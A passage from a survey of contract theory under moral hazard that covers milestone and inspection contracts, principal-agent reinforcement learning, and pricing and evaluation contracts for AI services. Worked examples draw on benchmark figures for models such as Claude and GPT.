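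Now suppose later work raises a poor product's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5. The average payment is 0.233 without an evaluation and at least 0.238 with one. The agent would expect to gain more after a poor result than after a good one, which weakens the incentive to do the early work well. Chen and Chiu's general rule uses the chance of success without later work, divided by the amount later work adds to that chance. They proved that if this ratio is higher for a poor product than for a good one, evaluating makes it more expensive to get the same work.

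The principal can also stop asking for later work after a poor result. If success is worth 1, the principal then earns about 0.49 in the second case, before subtracting any cost of the evaluation, compared with 0.47 without one. But later work on a poor product would have raised the chance of success by 0.2 at a cost of 0.1, so the evaluation benefits the principal but lowers total welfare.

These figures apply when both sides can see the evaluation's result. If only the principal sees it, the principal has a reason to call a poor product good, because the bonus after a good result is smaller. Chen and Chiu show that the principal can make a good report believable by also paying the agent a fixed sum whenever the report is good. In the first case that sum is 0.075, which raises the average payment to 0.225, so the principal would do better not to evaluate.

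### Paying halfway or stopping halfway

*The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) compares two ways to use an intermediate state that both sides can see. The agent takes a first action, the project moves to one of S states, and the agent then takes a final action. A pay-halfway contract adds a payment for the state to the payment for the final outcome. A terminate-halfway contract pays only for outcomes but ends the project if it reaches certain states.

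In one example, a task is worth 10 to an employer. Early effort costs the worker 8 and almost always leads to a good interim review, after which success is certain. Without early effort, the review is bad, and the worker can then succeed with probability 0.6 at a cost of 4, or with probability 0.1 at no cost. If the employer pays only for success, the best contract pays 8. The worker then skips the early effort and spends 4 after the bad review, and the employer earns 1.2. If the employer can threaten to stop the task after a bad review, paying about 8.08 for success induces the early effort, and the employer earns 1.9. If the employer instead pays the same amount for a good review, it earns 1.91, because the task still has a small chance of success after a bad review.

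How much either contract can help depends on what determines the state. In the table, N₁ is the number of first actions and N₂ is the number of final actions in each state. Each entry is the ratio, in extreme cases, of what that type of contract can earn to what the best ordinary contract can earn.

| What determines the state | Pay-halfway contract | Terminate-halfway contract |
|---|---|---|
| Each outcome can follow only one state | No gain | No gain |
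| Chance alone | No gain | On the order of S × N₂ |
| The first action alone | On the order of N₁ × N₂ | On the order of N₁ × N₂ |

In the first row, the outcome already reveals the state. In the second, the state carries no information about effort, so paying for it is wasteful, but stopping can still help. Suppose half of all research leads are promising. On a promising lead, work costs 0.1 and produces a success with probability 0.6 and otherwise a documented failure. Idling produces a success with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. On an unpromising lead, the agent can always produce a documented failure for free. A documented failure on a promising lead is good evidence of work, but a principal who pays for documented failures would also pay for one on every unpromising lead. Without the option to stop, the principal does best by paying nothing and earns 0.2. A principal who stops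 unpromising leads can pay 0.25 for a documented failure and earn 0.25.

For any two-stage project, a contract can earn at most on the order of S × N₁ × N₂ times as much as the best ordinary contract. The proof works by counting the critical values of a linear contract. In the cases that reach the limits in the table, costs grow exponentially from one action to the next, as they do in the cases where linear contracts perform worst. Typical projects should therefore gain much less.

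Neither type of contract always beats the other. Suppose method A finishes a job with probability 0.9 and otherwise ruins it. Method B finishes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it half done, and completing it then costs the agent 0.05. Both methods are free to try, and a finished job is worth 1. With an ordinary contract, the principal earns at most 0.9, by paying nothing and letting the agent use A. Adding the option to stop does not raise this amount. Paying 0.04 for a half-done job and 0.05 for success gets the agent to use B, and the principal earns 0.93.

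A principal who sees both the state and the outcome could set a separate payment for each combination of the two. Here, paying 0.05 only for completing a half-done job earns the principal 0.975, the project's entire welfare. Such a contract never does worse than the other two types as long as no outcome harms the principal, because paying nothing after a state discourages the agent just as much as stopping the project there. The limits in the table therefore matter mainly when milestone and final payments must be separate.

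Zhang and Fang also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a certain fixed percentage of the best contract based on outcomes alone. The same payments have to work in every state, much as if the principal faced several types of agent at once. If there are few states, the principal can solve one linear program for each combination of actions. With ten states and three final actions in each, there are 59,049 combinations for every first action.

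### Progress that only the agent sees

A principal cannot pay for a milestone without a way to confirm that the agent reached it. In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (2016), Green and Taylor studied a project that needs two breakthroughs, where only the agent knows when the first has happened. The best contract guarantees funding up to a certain date. If the agent reports the first breakthrough by then, the principal sets a short, firm deadline for the second. If not, the project goes on probation, and the principal may cancel it at random until the agent reports progress. The short deadline discourages false reports, because an agent who lies has little time left to achieve both breakthroughs. Özener's *Dynamic moral hazard with sequential tasks* (2019) derives the best long-term contract for two tasks that the agent must complete in order, with no fixed end date.

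The first stage may also be to find out whether the project is worth doing. In *Simple Contracts for Due Diligence and Execution*, Balmaceda, Caldentey and Cufré (2025) consider an expert who privately learns about a project over time and then recommends going ahead or giving up. The principal can either fix the length of the investigation and pay for the time, or pay according to what happens next and let the expert decide when to stop. In their numerical comparisons, fixing the length is better when the expert learns slowly or has valuable alternatives.

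If the expert decides when to stop, the principal may also want the expert to carry out the project, even if the principal could do so more cheaply. An expert who will share in the result has a reason to investigate carefully, so the principal can pay less for the investigation.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987) gives a different reason to consider progress that the agent can see. Their agent works continuously, watches output accumulate and can adjust effort at any moment. A bonus for reaching a quota would work badly because the agent would stop trying after meeting the quota or falling hopelessly behind. A fixed share of output gives the agent the same incentive at every point, and Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in their model the best contract is linear in total output.

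The result depends on the agent being risk-averse to a degree that does not change with wealth, and it allows negative payments. It therefore does not carry over to an agent with limited liability who hands over only the best of several outcomes.

### Setting payments state by state

Longer projects can pass through many states, with a new contract in each. The standard model of such a project is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the principal offers a contract in each state, the agent takes a hidden action, and the outcome determines both the payment and the next state.

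The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the principal's contract in every state is the best one from that point on. The principal can find it by working backwards. In a final state, the principal solves the standard contract problem, with a linear program for each action. In an earlier state, the programs also include what the agent expects to earn later.

Ivanov and colleagues reach the same solution by alternating between the two parties:

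1. Start with any payments, such as zero in every state.
2. Work out the agent's best response in each state to every contract the principal might offer there, assuming that later payments stay as they are.
3. Work out the principal's best contracts against that response.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the contracts stop changing.

The contracts in the final states are correct after the first round, because nothing follows them. The next round corrects the contracts in the states just before those, and so on. If the project has T steps after the first state, the procedure finishes in at most T + 1 rounds. Its advantage over working backwards directly is that each party faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which a program can solve by trial and error without knowing the probabilities in advance.

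If the project has no final step, the procedure can loop forever. In one example, the principal earns 1.5 each time the project changes state and must pay the agent 1.25 to leave the first state. Once the agent expects this payment whenever the project is in the first state, leaving becomes less attractive, and the required payment rises to 1.65. The principal then stops paying, the agent expects nothing, and 1.25 seems enough again.

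To test the method, Ivanov and colleagues trained neural networks on three randomly generated projects, each with ten levels of decisions and 1,023 states. The learned contracts earned the principal about 2% less than the optimum when the agent always responded perfectly, even though the principal aimed for the right action in only about 90% of states. The errors were probably in states that the project rarely reached or where the choice made little difference.

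The researchers also tested the method on the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid and collect coins. Each agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal wants to maximise their total reward while paying as little as possible. On a 7 × 7 grid, payments worth just over 30% of that total brought newly trained agents close to full cooperation. Paying the same amount as a fixed share of the rewards achieved less. On a 3 × 3 grid, the learned payments did no better than the fixed share until the researchers increased them by a further 10% of the total reward.

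The Coin Game results provide little evidence about hidden work, because the principal sees every move. The tests on random projects hid the agent's actions, but during training the principal had access to the agent's own estimates of each action's value, which an outside contractor would be unlikely to share.

Other researchers have changed what the principal chooses. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) trains a principal that offers linear contracts to several learning agents. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* by Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026), the principal chooses how to recruit the agents as well as how to pay them.

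An agent may also misjudge how its actions affect the project. In the earlier example with good and bad states, suppose the agent believes that effort leads to the good state with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. The principal can then induce effort by paying 0.143 for the good state instead of 0.167. The principal gains, but the agent would have been better off idling. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, found a similar effect in small random projects. A principal who knew the agent's mistaken beliefs promised more than it would to a well-informed agent, but paid less on average and earned more. The paper also covers a principal who learns the agent's beliefs from its choices, but this principal must be able to see the agent's actions.

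### Threats and promises

A principal who can commit to future payments may do better than in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Ivanov and colleagues give a two-step example. At each step, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.1 to 0.9. Each good outcome is worth 14/9 to the principal. In equilibrium, the principal pays 1 for each good outcome and expects to earn 1 in total.

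Suppose the principal instead announces that it will pay nothing for the second step if the first outcome is bad. The agent now has more to lose from a bad start, so a payment of 0.9 is enough at the first step, and the principal expects about 1.06. (The paper gives 1.04, which leaves out the chance of a good second outcome without effort.) But the first outcome is bad 10% of the time even when the agent works. The principal then has to carry out the threat, although paying for effort at the second step would be better for both sides.

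In larger projects, the agent can often reach the same state by different routes. Payments that depend only on the current state cannot reward one route over another. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, proved that such payments can earn the principal less than payments that depend on the project's whole history. Good state-based payments are also harder to compute. It is NP-hard to find ones within a certain fixed percentage of the best, while a polynomial-time algorithm can find nearly optimal history-based payments.

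The algorithm is fast because it summarises the whole history in one number, the promise, which is the agent's expected gain from here on. In the first two-stage example, an agent who opens stage 2 holds a promise of 0.2. At each step, the principal chooses payments and a new promise for every possible next state that together deliver the current promise and make the intended action worthwhile for the agent. The algorithm considers only promises on a fine grid and works backwards from the last step.

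Because of the rounding, the agent might gain up to a small amount ε by doing something else. Bollini and colleagues correct this with the same small change to the payments that Ezra and colleagues used to settle ties. Over H steps, the change lowers the principal's payoff by at most (H + 1)√ε. With ten steps and an ε of one millionth, the loss is at most 0.011, where each step brings the principal at most 1. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studies history-based policies when each party also sees things the other does not.

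### Paying to inspect the work

A principal can pay to inspect the work instead of inferring effort from outcomes. In the freelancer example, working costs the freelancer 0.3 and raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose the client can pay 0.1 to find out whether the freelancer worked.

| Contract | Client's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Pay 0.5 for success and never inspect | 0.40 |
| Inspect every success and pay 0.375 if the freelancer worked | 0.42 |
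| Inspect 30% of projects at random and pay 1 if the freelancer worked | 0.47 |

Under the second contract, an idle freelancer can no longer profit from a lucky success, so the payment only has to cover the cost of working. Under the third contract, the client pays for the work itself, whatever the result. The client can inspect less often because each inspection carries a larger reward. By inspecting 3% of projects and paying 10, the client would earn almost 0.5, the project's entire welfare, but would sometimes owe ten times what the project is worth.

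Mistakes make inspection less useful. If an idle freelancer passes one inspection in ten, the client has to inspect a third of projects under the last contract, and earns 0.43. The client must also be able to commit to inspecting. Once the freelancer has done the work, the client would rather skip the inspection, because it costs money and, under the last contract, triggers the payment. A freelancer who expects the client to skip it has no reason to work.

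*Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) studies this choice for an agent with a longer list of actions and a project that succeeds or fails. The principal agrees on an action with the agent, can pay to check for some of the others, and withholds payment if a check shows that the agent broke the agreement. The principal can motivate the agent by paying more or by checking more. An efficient algorithm finds the best random inspection plan when the cost of checking is submodular, but no efficient algorithm can always find it when the cost is XOS.

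## Contracts for work done by AI services

When a client pays for work done by an AI system, the agent in the contract is usually the company that runs the system. This provider can send a request to a strong model or a cheap one, and can let the model compute for a long or a short time. It bears the cost of both choices, and the client sees neither. (Whether an AI model would itself respond to pay is a separate question.)

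### What payment per token rewards

Most providers charge either a subscription or a price per token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that both create moral hazard. Payment per token gives the provider a reason to produce more tokens than the task needs. The provider earns the same from a subscription however good the answers are, so it gains by computing less. They cite a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex tasks. Claude Code's creator traced the drop to two changes, one that let the model decide how long to think and another that set its default effort to medium. Both changes saved computation, which a subscription rewards, but they also made the tool faster.

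*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition does not necessarily solve the problem. In the paper's example, a provider can answer quickly or reason at length, and it charges its costs plus 25%. The client values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

| Provider's mode | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Client's gain | Provider's profit | Total gain |
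|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Long reasoning | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The only rival's best offer would leave the client with $0.38, so the client stays with this provider in either mode. The provider therefore chooses long reasoning, which quadruples its profit and lowers the total gain by $0.35. In experiments with open models on mathematics, science and open-ended questions, Artola Velasco and colleagues found inefficiencies of up to 19%. They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and a quality, and the winner's pay depends on how much more value it offers than the runner-up.

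A provider can also misreport the number of tokens, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proves that if every character has the same price, only payment per character removes the incentive to misreport. But payment per character still rewards long answers, and it does not prevent model substitution, where the provider bills for a strong model while running a weak one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) discusses model substitution and cites evidence that it is hard to detect from the answers alone.

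A client's staff can also cause waste if their employer treats token use as a sign of hard work. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated employees who supervise a coding agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agent used 21,100 tokens per bug and fixed 48.8% of the bugs when the simulated employees had instructions to keep it working, compared with 9,400 tokens and 48.2% when they had instructions to get a correct result at low cost. On the hardest bugs, however, the success rate was 39.8% with the first instructions and 25% with the second. Since the researchers told the simulated employees how to behave, the experiment measures the effects of wasteful supervision, not whether token-based rewards cause it.

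Xu and colleagues want companies to reward successes per dollar of computing cost instead. This target leaves out how much a success is worth. A company that would gain $1,000 from fixing a hard bug should keep paying for attempts long after its average cost per success has started to rise.

Payment per token does have one practical advantage, since it protects the provider when a task takes more tokens than expected. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the token use of coding agents varies widely and is hard to predict, and concluded that charging for consumption will probably remain the most practical option for now. A provider paid only for results bears this risk itself. The models below assume that the provider cares only about averages, which is more plausible for one with thousands of similar tasks than for one with a few large projects.

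Some companies already recommend paying for results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that Amazon, in its 2026 guidance for businesses, suggests paying for AI recruitment with one fee for each suitable candidate screened and another for each hire. They expect that only large clients will be able to negotiate such terms if a few providers come to dominate the market.

### Choosing a model and a number of tokens

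In the model of Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, the provider picks an AI model and a number of tokens, x. The quality of the work is

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest quality the AI model can reach and k determines how quickly it gets there. Each token costs the provider c. Under a linear contract with share α, the provider earns αq(x) − cx and the client earns (1 − α)q(x), with quality measured by its value to the client.

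The first token adds quality at a rate of Mk, which is worth αMk to the provider. The provider therefore does nothing unless αMk exceeds c, or equivalently unless α exceeds the activation threshold

τ = c/(Mk).

Above this threshold, the provider keeps adding tokens until the next one would earn only what it costs. This happens when αMk·e^(−kx) = c, which gives x = ln(α/τ)/k. Substituting this into the formula for quality gives M(1 − τ/α), so the client's gain is

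(1 − α) × M(1 − τ/α) = M(1 + τ − α − τ/α).

As α rises, the term −α lowers the client's gain at a constant rate, while −τ/α raises it at a rate of τ/α². The two effects balance when α² = τ, so the best share is √τ.

Suppose M is 0.8, k is 0.005 and each token costs 0.00016. Then τ is 0.04 and the best share is 0.2.

| Share | Tokens | Quality | Provider's gain | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
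| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 183 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 322 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 505 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 644 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0 |

The last row shows the number of tokens that is best for the two parties together, because a provider who receives the whole reward weighs its full value against the cost. At the share that is best for the client, the provider uses exactly half as many tokens. This holds for any values of M, k and c, because ln(√τ/τ) is half of ln(1/τ).

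The number of tokens rises smoothly with the share, so the formula for √τ replaces the earlier search through a list of critical values. But the provider still switches from one AI model to another at a critical value.

### Switching to the stronger model

After choosing the best number of tokens, the provider's gain from an AI model is

U(α) = M(α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)).

If the provider also has a weaker model with M = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, it prefers that model at low shares and switches to the stronger one at a share of about 0.22, where the two gains are equal. Sreenivas and Larson proved that when the weaker model has the lower activation threshold, there is exactly one such switching share, though it may be above 1, in which case the provider never uses the stronger model. When the stronger model has the lower threshold, the provider uses it at every share that gets any work done.

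The option of a weaker model changes the client's best contract. A share of 0.2 was best when only the stronger model was available, but at that share the provider now uses the weaker model and the client gains 0.38. If the client raises the share just past 0.22, the provider uses the stronger model and the client's gain rises back to 0.51. If the client wanted only the weaker model, it would offer √0.01 = 0.1 and gain about 0.41. To find the best share overall, the client finds the best share for each model within the range where the provider would choose that model, then compares the client's gains.

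The number of tokens can fall when the provider switches to the stronger model. If k is 0.005 for both models, the number falls from about 620 to about 340, while quality rises from 0.48 to 0.65. A client who measured effort by the token count would therefore think the provider had started to work less.

With more than two AI models, the provider may skip one. Sreenivas and Larson give an example of three models with quality ceilings of 10, 11 and 50 and thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The middle model is only slightly better than the first but has a much higher threshold, so the provider goes directly from the first to the third.

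Some AI models reason for hundreds of tokens before they have any chance of giving a correct answer. These burn-in tokens are a fixed cost, so they raise the share at which the provider breaks even without changing how many further tokens it wants to use. For the smallest DeepSeek model in the experiments, the break-even share for mathematics questions, calculated from the fitted numbers, is almost three times the activation threshold.

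### Testing the predicted switch

Sreenivas and Larson measured the accuracy of six small open-weight models at different token limits. They used 2,962 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. The formula for quality, with burn-in tokens added, fitted the measurements closely.

They then trained a learning program to act as the provider. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program received a random share, picked one of two AI models and one of 21 token limits, and earned its share of the accuracy on 16 questions minus the cost of the tokens. The researchers did not give the program the formula for quality, but they did give it inputs that suited the shape of the predicted gains. These are the results for the six pairings on MATH.

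| Cheaper model | More expensive model | Predicted switching share | Learned switching share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DeepSeek R1 1.5B | Above 1 | Always the cheaper model |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | Gemma 4 E4B | None | Always the more expensive model |

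The researchers tested eight pairings on MMLU-Pro. Six had a predicted switching share between 0 and 1, and their learned shares ranged from almost equal to the prediction (0.409 against 0.410) to about 16% below it (0.286 against 0.339). In the other two, the program always used the AI model that the theory predicted.

These errors are small, but they matter to a client who offers exactly the predicted share. In six of the ten pairings with a switch, the learning program switched later than predicted, so the client would have got the weaker model. As in the earlier examples, offering slightly more than the predicted share is safer.

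The researchers also trained a program to act as the client on MATH. It tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds against a provider that had already finished learning, and settled close to the predicted best share. In another test, they replaced the provider's learning program with larger language models instructed to maximise profit. These picked the stronger model more often as the share rose, but used fewer tokens than is optimal under the theory.

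The costs in these experiments were not market prices, and Sreenivas and Larson chose most of them so that a switch would occur. The results show that a program built to maximise profit can find the predicted response by trial and error, but they do not show that commercial providers behave this way.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

So far we have assumed that the client learns the quality of the work for free. A fixed cost of checking every answer does not change the best share, but it can make the contract not worth offering. In the example with one AI model, the client gains 0.51 at the best share, so it would not offer the contract if checking cost more than that.

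Saig and colleagues study contracts that reduce the client's spending on evaluation. The client first sees a free but rough signal, such as the length of an answer or the results of a few tests. Depending on the signal, the client either pays the provider immediately or buys a more accurate evaluation and pays according to the outcome. This evaluation gives only better evidence about the quality of the work, whereas the inspections described earlier reveal the agent's action.

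The cost of evaluation can use up the entire net value of a project. Suppose a strong model costs the provider 1 and produces work worth 2, while a weak model costs nothing and produces worthless work. The free signal is the same in both cases, so the client can tell them apart only with an evaluation that costs 1. To get the strong model, the client has to pay 1 for the evaluation and 1 to the provider, which leaves nothing. If the client could trust the provider, they would gain 1 in total. In the standard model, a linear contract always leaves the principal part of the value of a worthwhile project, but only because the principal sees the outcome for free.

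### When the best checking rule is easy to find

Once the client has decided which signals lead to an evaluation, finding the best payments is a linear program. The hard part is choosing those signals, because ℓ possible signals allow 2^ℓ evaluation rules. Saig and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms for two cases, assuming that better results are relatively more likely when the provider uses a more expensive model:

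- **The provider has a fixed number of models.** Some optimal contract evaluates no more signals than there are models, so the client can ignore most rules.
- **The two checks are independent for each model.** This is roughly true when the client tests two separate random samples of tasks. The cheapest way to get the most expensive model then involves paying for at most one signal and one evaluation outcome.

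In general, it is NP-hard to approximate the best contract within any constant factor. The proof uses a network in which each node is a signal and each link is a shortcut the provider could take. Evaluating a signal reveals whether the provider took any shortcut linked to that node, so the client has to evaluate at least one end of every link. The client saves money on the nodes it doesn't evaluate, but no two of these can be linked. Finding the largest such set of nodes is a standard problem that is hard even to approximate.

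A client can avoid this difficulty by using a first check with few possible results. A check with three results allows only eight evaluation rules, and a computer can solve the linear programs for all of them.

### Evaluating at random

Random evaluation seems to solve the problem of cost, but it leaves the client with no best contract. In the example where evaluation used up all the value, the client could evaluate 1% of the work and pay 100 whenever the evaluated work was good. The provider would still earn 1 on average from using the strong model, and the client would gain 0.99. But as with the random inspections of the freelancer, the client could always do better by checking less often and paying more.

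Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions that rule this out. Under the first, the client cannot commit to a probability of evaluation, so it evaluates some but not all of the work only if it is indifferent between evaluating and not evaluating. Under the second, an evaluation can lower the provider's pay but not raise it. A best contract exists under either restriction, and in the example above both bring the client's gain back to zero.

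In other cases, random evaluation still helps. In one example with three actions, the client's expected cost is 6.6 when it always evaluates after a particular signal, but random evaluation lowers the cost to 6.315 under the first restriction and 6.375 under the second.

### Experiments with answers and code

To test question answering, Saig and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o, all older OpenAI models. The client could see for free whether an answer had at least 250 characters, and could pay $0.30 to find out whether it was better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The researchers assumed that such a better answer was worth $2.

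The best adaptive contract pays $0.03 for a long answer without evaluating it. It evaluates short answers and pays $0.47 for those that beat the reference. This gets the provider to use GPT-4o and earns the client $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without adaptive checking. Evaluating every answer would leave the client at most $0.78. Under the adaptive contract, evaluation costs only about $0.03 per answer on average because just 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short.

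By these numbers, the provider also does well, receiving about $0.05 per answer for using a model that costs it about half a cent. When the researchers repeated the calculation on random resamples of the prompts, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time.

The contract may be easy to exploit, though, because Saig and colleagues warn that a provider could adjust the length of its answers. A short answer from GPT-4o mini beats the reference 39% of the time and so earns $0.18 on average, compared with $0.03 for a long one. If the provider could shorten all its answers without making them worse, it would earn far more with the cheap model, and the client would have to pay for an evaluation every time. A first check works best when the provider cannot change the result of the check without also changing the quality of the work.

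Unit tests are harder to manipulate. The second experiment used success rates and costs for six OpenAI models on 500 bugs from SWE-bench. GPT-5 fixed 65% of them, and GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. These rates are so close that a payment for fixing a single bug would have to average about 11 times GPT-5's cost to make the provider prefer GPT-5. Testing the provider on more bugs makes the two models easier to tell apart, which reduces the payment needed.

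In the basic version, the client first tests the provider on two bugs and can then pay to test it on eight more. When testing is cheap, the best contract has the client run the larger test only after two successes. At higher costs, the client runs it only after two failures, and at still higher costs, never. At one particular cost per test, the cheapest combination was three initial tests and 17 further ones.

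The researchers assumed that GPT-5 is always worth its cost to the client, and that success on each bug is an independent draw at the model's average success rate. When they correlated the tests or randomly changed the probabilities, the best contract still called for evaluation after at most one of the possible signals.

### When the client can leave at any time

Clients can usually cancel an AI service at any time, and they often decide based on how well it has worked. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that such cancellations can undermine contracts that would work for a fixed number of tasks.

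The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests AI agents on 50 SWE-bench bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 had a success rate of 0.61 at a total cost of $27.03, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of 0.50 at a total cost of $8.05. If a client wants the provider to use Opus but pays for each success and leaves after the first one, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. It therefore picks Sonnet, which reaches a success more cheaply.

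| Model | Cost per attempt | Average attempts until a success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $0.54 | 1.64 | $0.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $0.16 | 2 | $0.32 |

(Dividing the totals for all 50 bugs by the success rates gives about 44 and 16, the same ratio.) Raising the payment does not help, because the provider receives the higher payment with either model. In general, payment per success fails with such a client whenever using the better model multiplies the cost by more than it multiplies the success rate.

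For a fixed number of tasks that each succeed or fail, the contract with the lowest expected payment pays only if every task succeeds. If the client instead stays until a task fails, every sequence of tasks includes a failure, so this contract never pays and the provider uses the cheaper model.

### Paying according to the likelihood ratio

The provider may not know when the client will leave, so Velasevic and colleagues look for a contract that makes the better model worthwhile under every possible rule for leaving. They minimise the largest payment the client might have to make.

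The best contract uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed results under the cheaper model divided by their probability under the better one. When the client leaves, it pays a fixed amount B if the ratio is at most 1, and nothing otherwise. With Opus and Sonnet, each success multiplies the ratio by 0.50/0.61 (about 0.82), and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39 (about 1.28). The client therefore pays B if at least about 55.5% of the tasks have succeeded.

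For a given rule for leaving, the amount needed is

B = (extra expected cost of the better model) / (total variation distance).

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of results. If the client always leaves after one task, the formula becomes the freelancer formula. The distance is then 0.61 − 0.50 = 0.11 and the extra cost is $0.38, so B is $3.45.

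If the client leaves after the first success, the contract pays only when the first attempt succeeds, because one failure followed by one success has a ratio of about 1.05. Using Opus raises the provider's chance of receiving the payment by 0.11, as before. The extra cost up to the first success is $0.56, so B has to be $5.13.

To cover every possible rule for leaving, the client has to offer the largest amount that any of them requires. The contract also needs a maximum length, because no single payment could cover an unlimited number of tasks. The extra cost of the better model grows with the number of tasks, while the total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

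The number of rules for leaving grows extremely fast with the maximum number of tasks, but the client does not have to check each one. For any proposed B, an algorithm works backwards from the last task to find the rule under which the provider gains the most by using the cheaper model. A search over B then finds the smallest amount that removes this gain. When tasks only succeed or fail and do not affect one another, the algorithm needs to track only how many have succeeded and how many have failed, which gives about 20,000 cases for 200 tasks.

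### Protecting an honest provider

Under this contract, a provider that keeps its promise to use Opus goes unpaid 39% of the time if the client leaves after one task. The client can be more lenient, for example by withholding payment only when the ratio exceeds 10. An honest provider then goes unpaid with probability at most 1/10, no matter when the client leaves. But a provider that uses the cheaper model is also more likely to be paid, so B has to be larger. In calculations for Opus and Sonnet with limits of 25 to 200 tasks, the extra cost of letting the client leave at any time was higher for more lenient contracts and for longer ones.

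The client may not know how well the cheaper model performs, so Velasevic and colleagues give a test that needs only a promised average quality, s₀. A score starts at 1. Before seeing each result, the client picks a stake λ within certain limits. The client then multiplies the score by 1 + λ(s₀ − s), where s is the result's quality. The score rises when quality is below s₀ and falls when it is above. If the provider keeps its promise, the probability that the score ever exceeds 10 is at most 1/10.

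With s₀ = 0.61 and a stake of about 0.46, the score exactly equals the likelihood ratio for Opus and Sonnet. Nearby stakes raised the required payment only slightly. The test shows only when the client should pay, and calculating the amount still requires the success rates and costs of both models.

A contract designed to deter the use of one cheaper model may also deter the use of others. In a calculation for up to 25 tasks, a contract for Claude Sonnet 4.5, designed against Sonnet 3.7 as the alternative, also deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard. In an artificial example, however, Velasevic and colleagues found that such a contract could fail to deter the use of a model that was both less accurate and more expensive than the original alternative.

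All of these tests are calculations from benchmark figures, and no provider worked under the contracts. With only 50 bugs in the benchmark, the statistical error in the difference between two success rates is roughly 0.1, about as large as the 0.11 difference between Opus and Sonnet. A client who used this benchmark to set B could set it far too high or too low, because B is inversely proportional to the difference.

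### Several attempts, one submission

The provider in Sreenivas and Larson's model makes a single choice of AI model and token limit. The provider in Saig and colleagues' model also chooses once, and only the client acts in steps. In Velasevic and colleagues' model, the provider works through a series of tasks and can use earlier results to decide which AI model handles the next one. But it chooses between only two rules for making these decisions, and the client decides when to stop. In the sequential contracts of Ezra and colleagues, by contrast, the agent decides what to try next and when to stop, and hands over one result.

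That is a better description of a coding agent that makes several attempts at a bug, tests each one and submits the best. Suppose a fix is worth $5 to the client, and the provider can try Sonnet, Opus or both, at the costs and success rates above. For now, assume that the attempts are independent and that the provider can tell whether a fix works.

| What the provider does | Payment needed for a fix | Chance of a fix | Client's expected gain |
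|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet only | $0.32 | 0.50 | $2.34 |
| Opus only, when it could have used Sonnet instead | $3.45 | 0.61 | $0.94 |
| Both, chosen together in advance | $1.77 | 0.805 | $2.60 |
| Sonnet, then Opus if Sonnet fails | $0.89 | 0.805 | $3.31 |

A client who insists on the better model pays almost four times as much as one who lets the provider start with the cheaper model, and is less likely to get a fix. Weitzman's rule gives the order in the last row, because Sonnet has the lower cost per success. A provider that is paid per success and keeps using the cheaper model until it succeeds is therefore doing what would be best for both parties, as long as the client loses nothing from failed attempts. This becomes a problem when the client has to wait for each attempt, check it or repair the damage it causes.

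The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a bug that one model cannot fix is likely to be hard for another. Suppose Opus can fix only 30% of the bugs that Sonnet cannot. The payment needed for the second attempt then rises to $1.80 and the client's gain falls to $2.08, so the client would do better to pay only enough for Sonnet.

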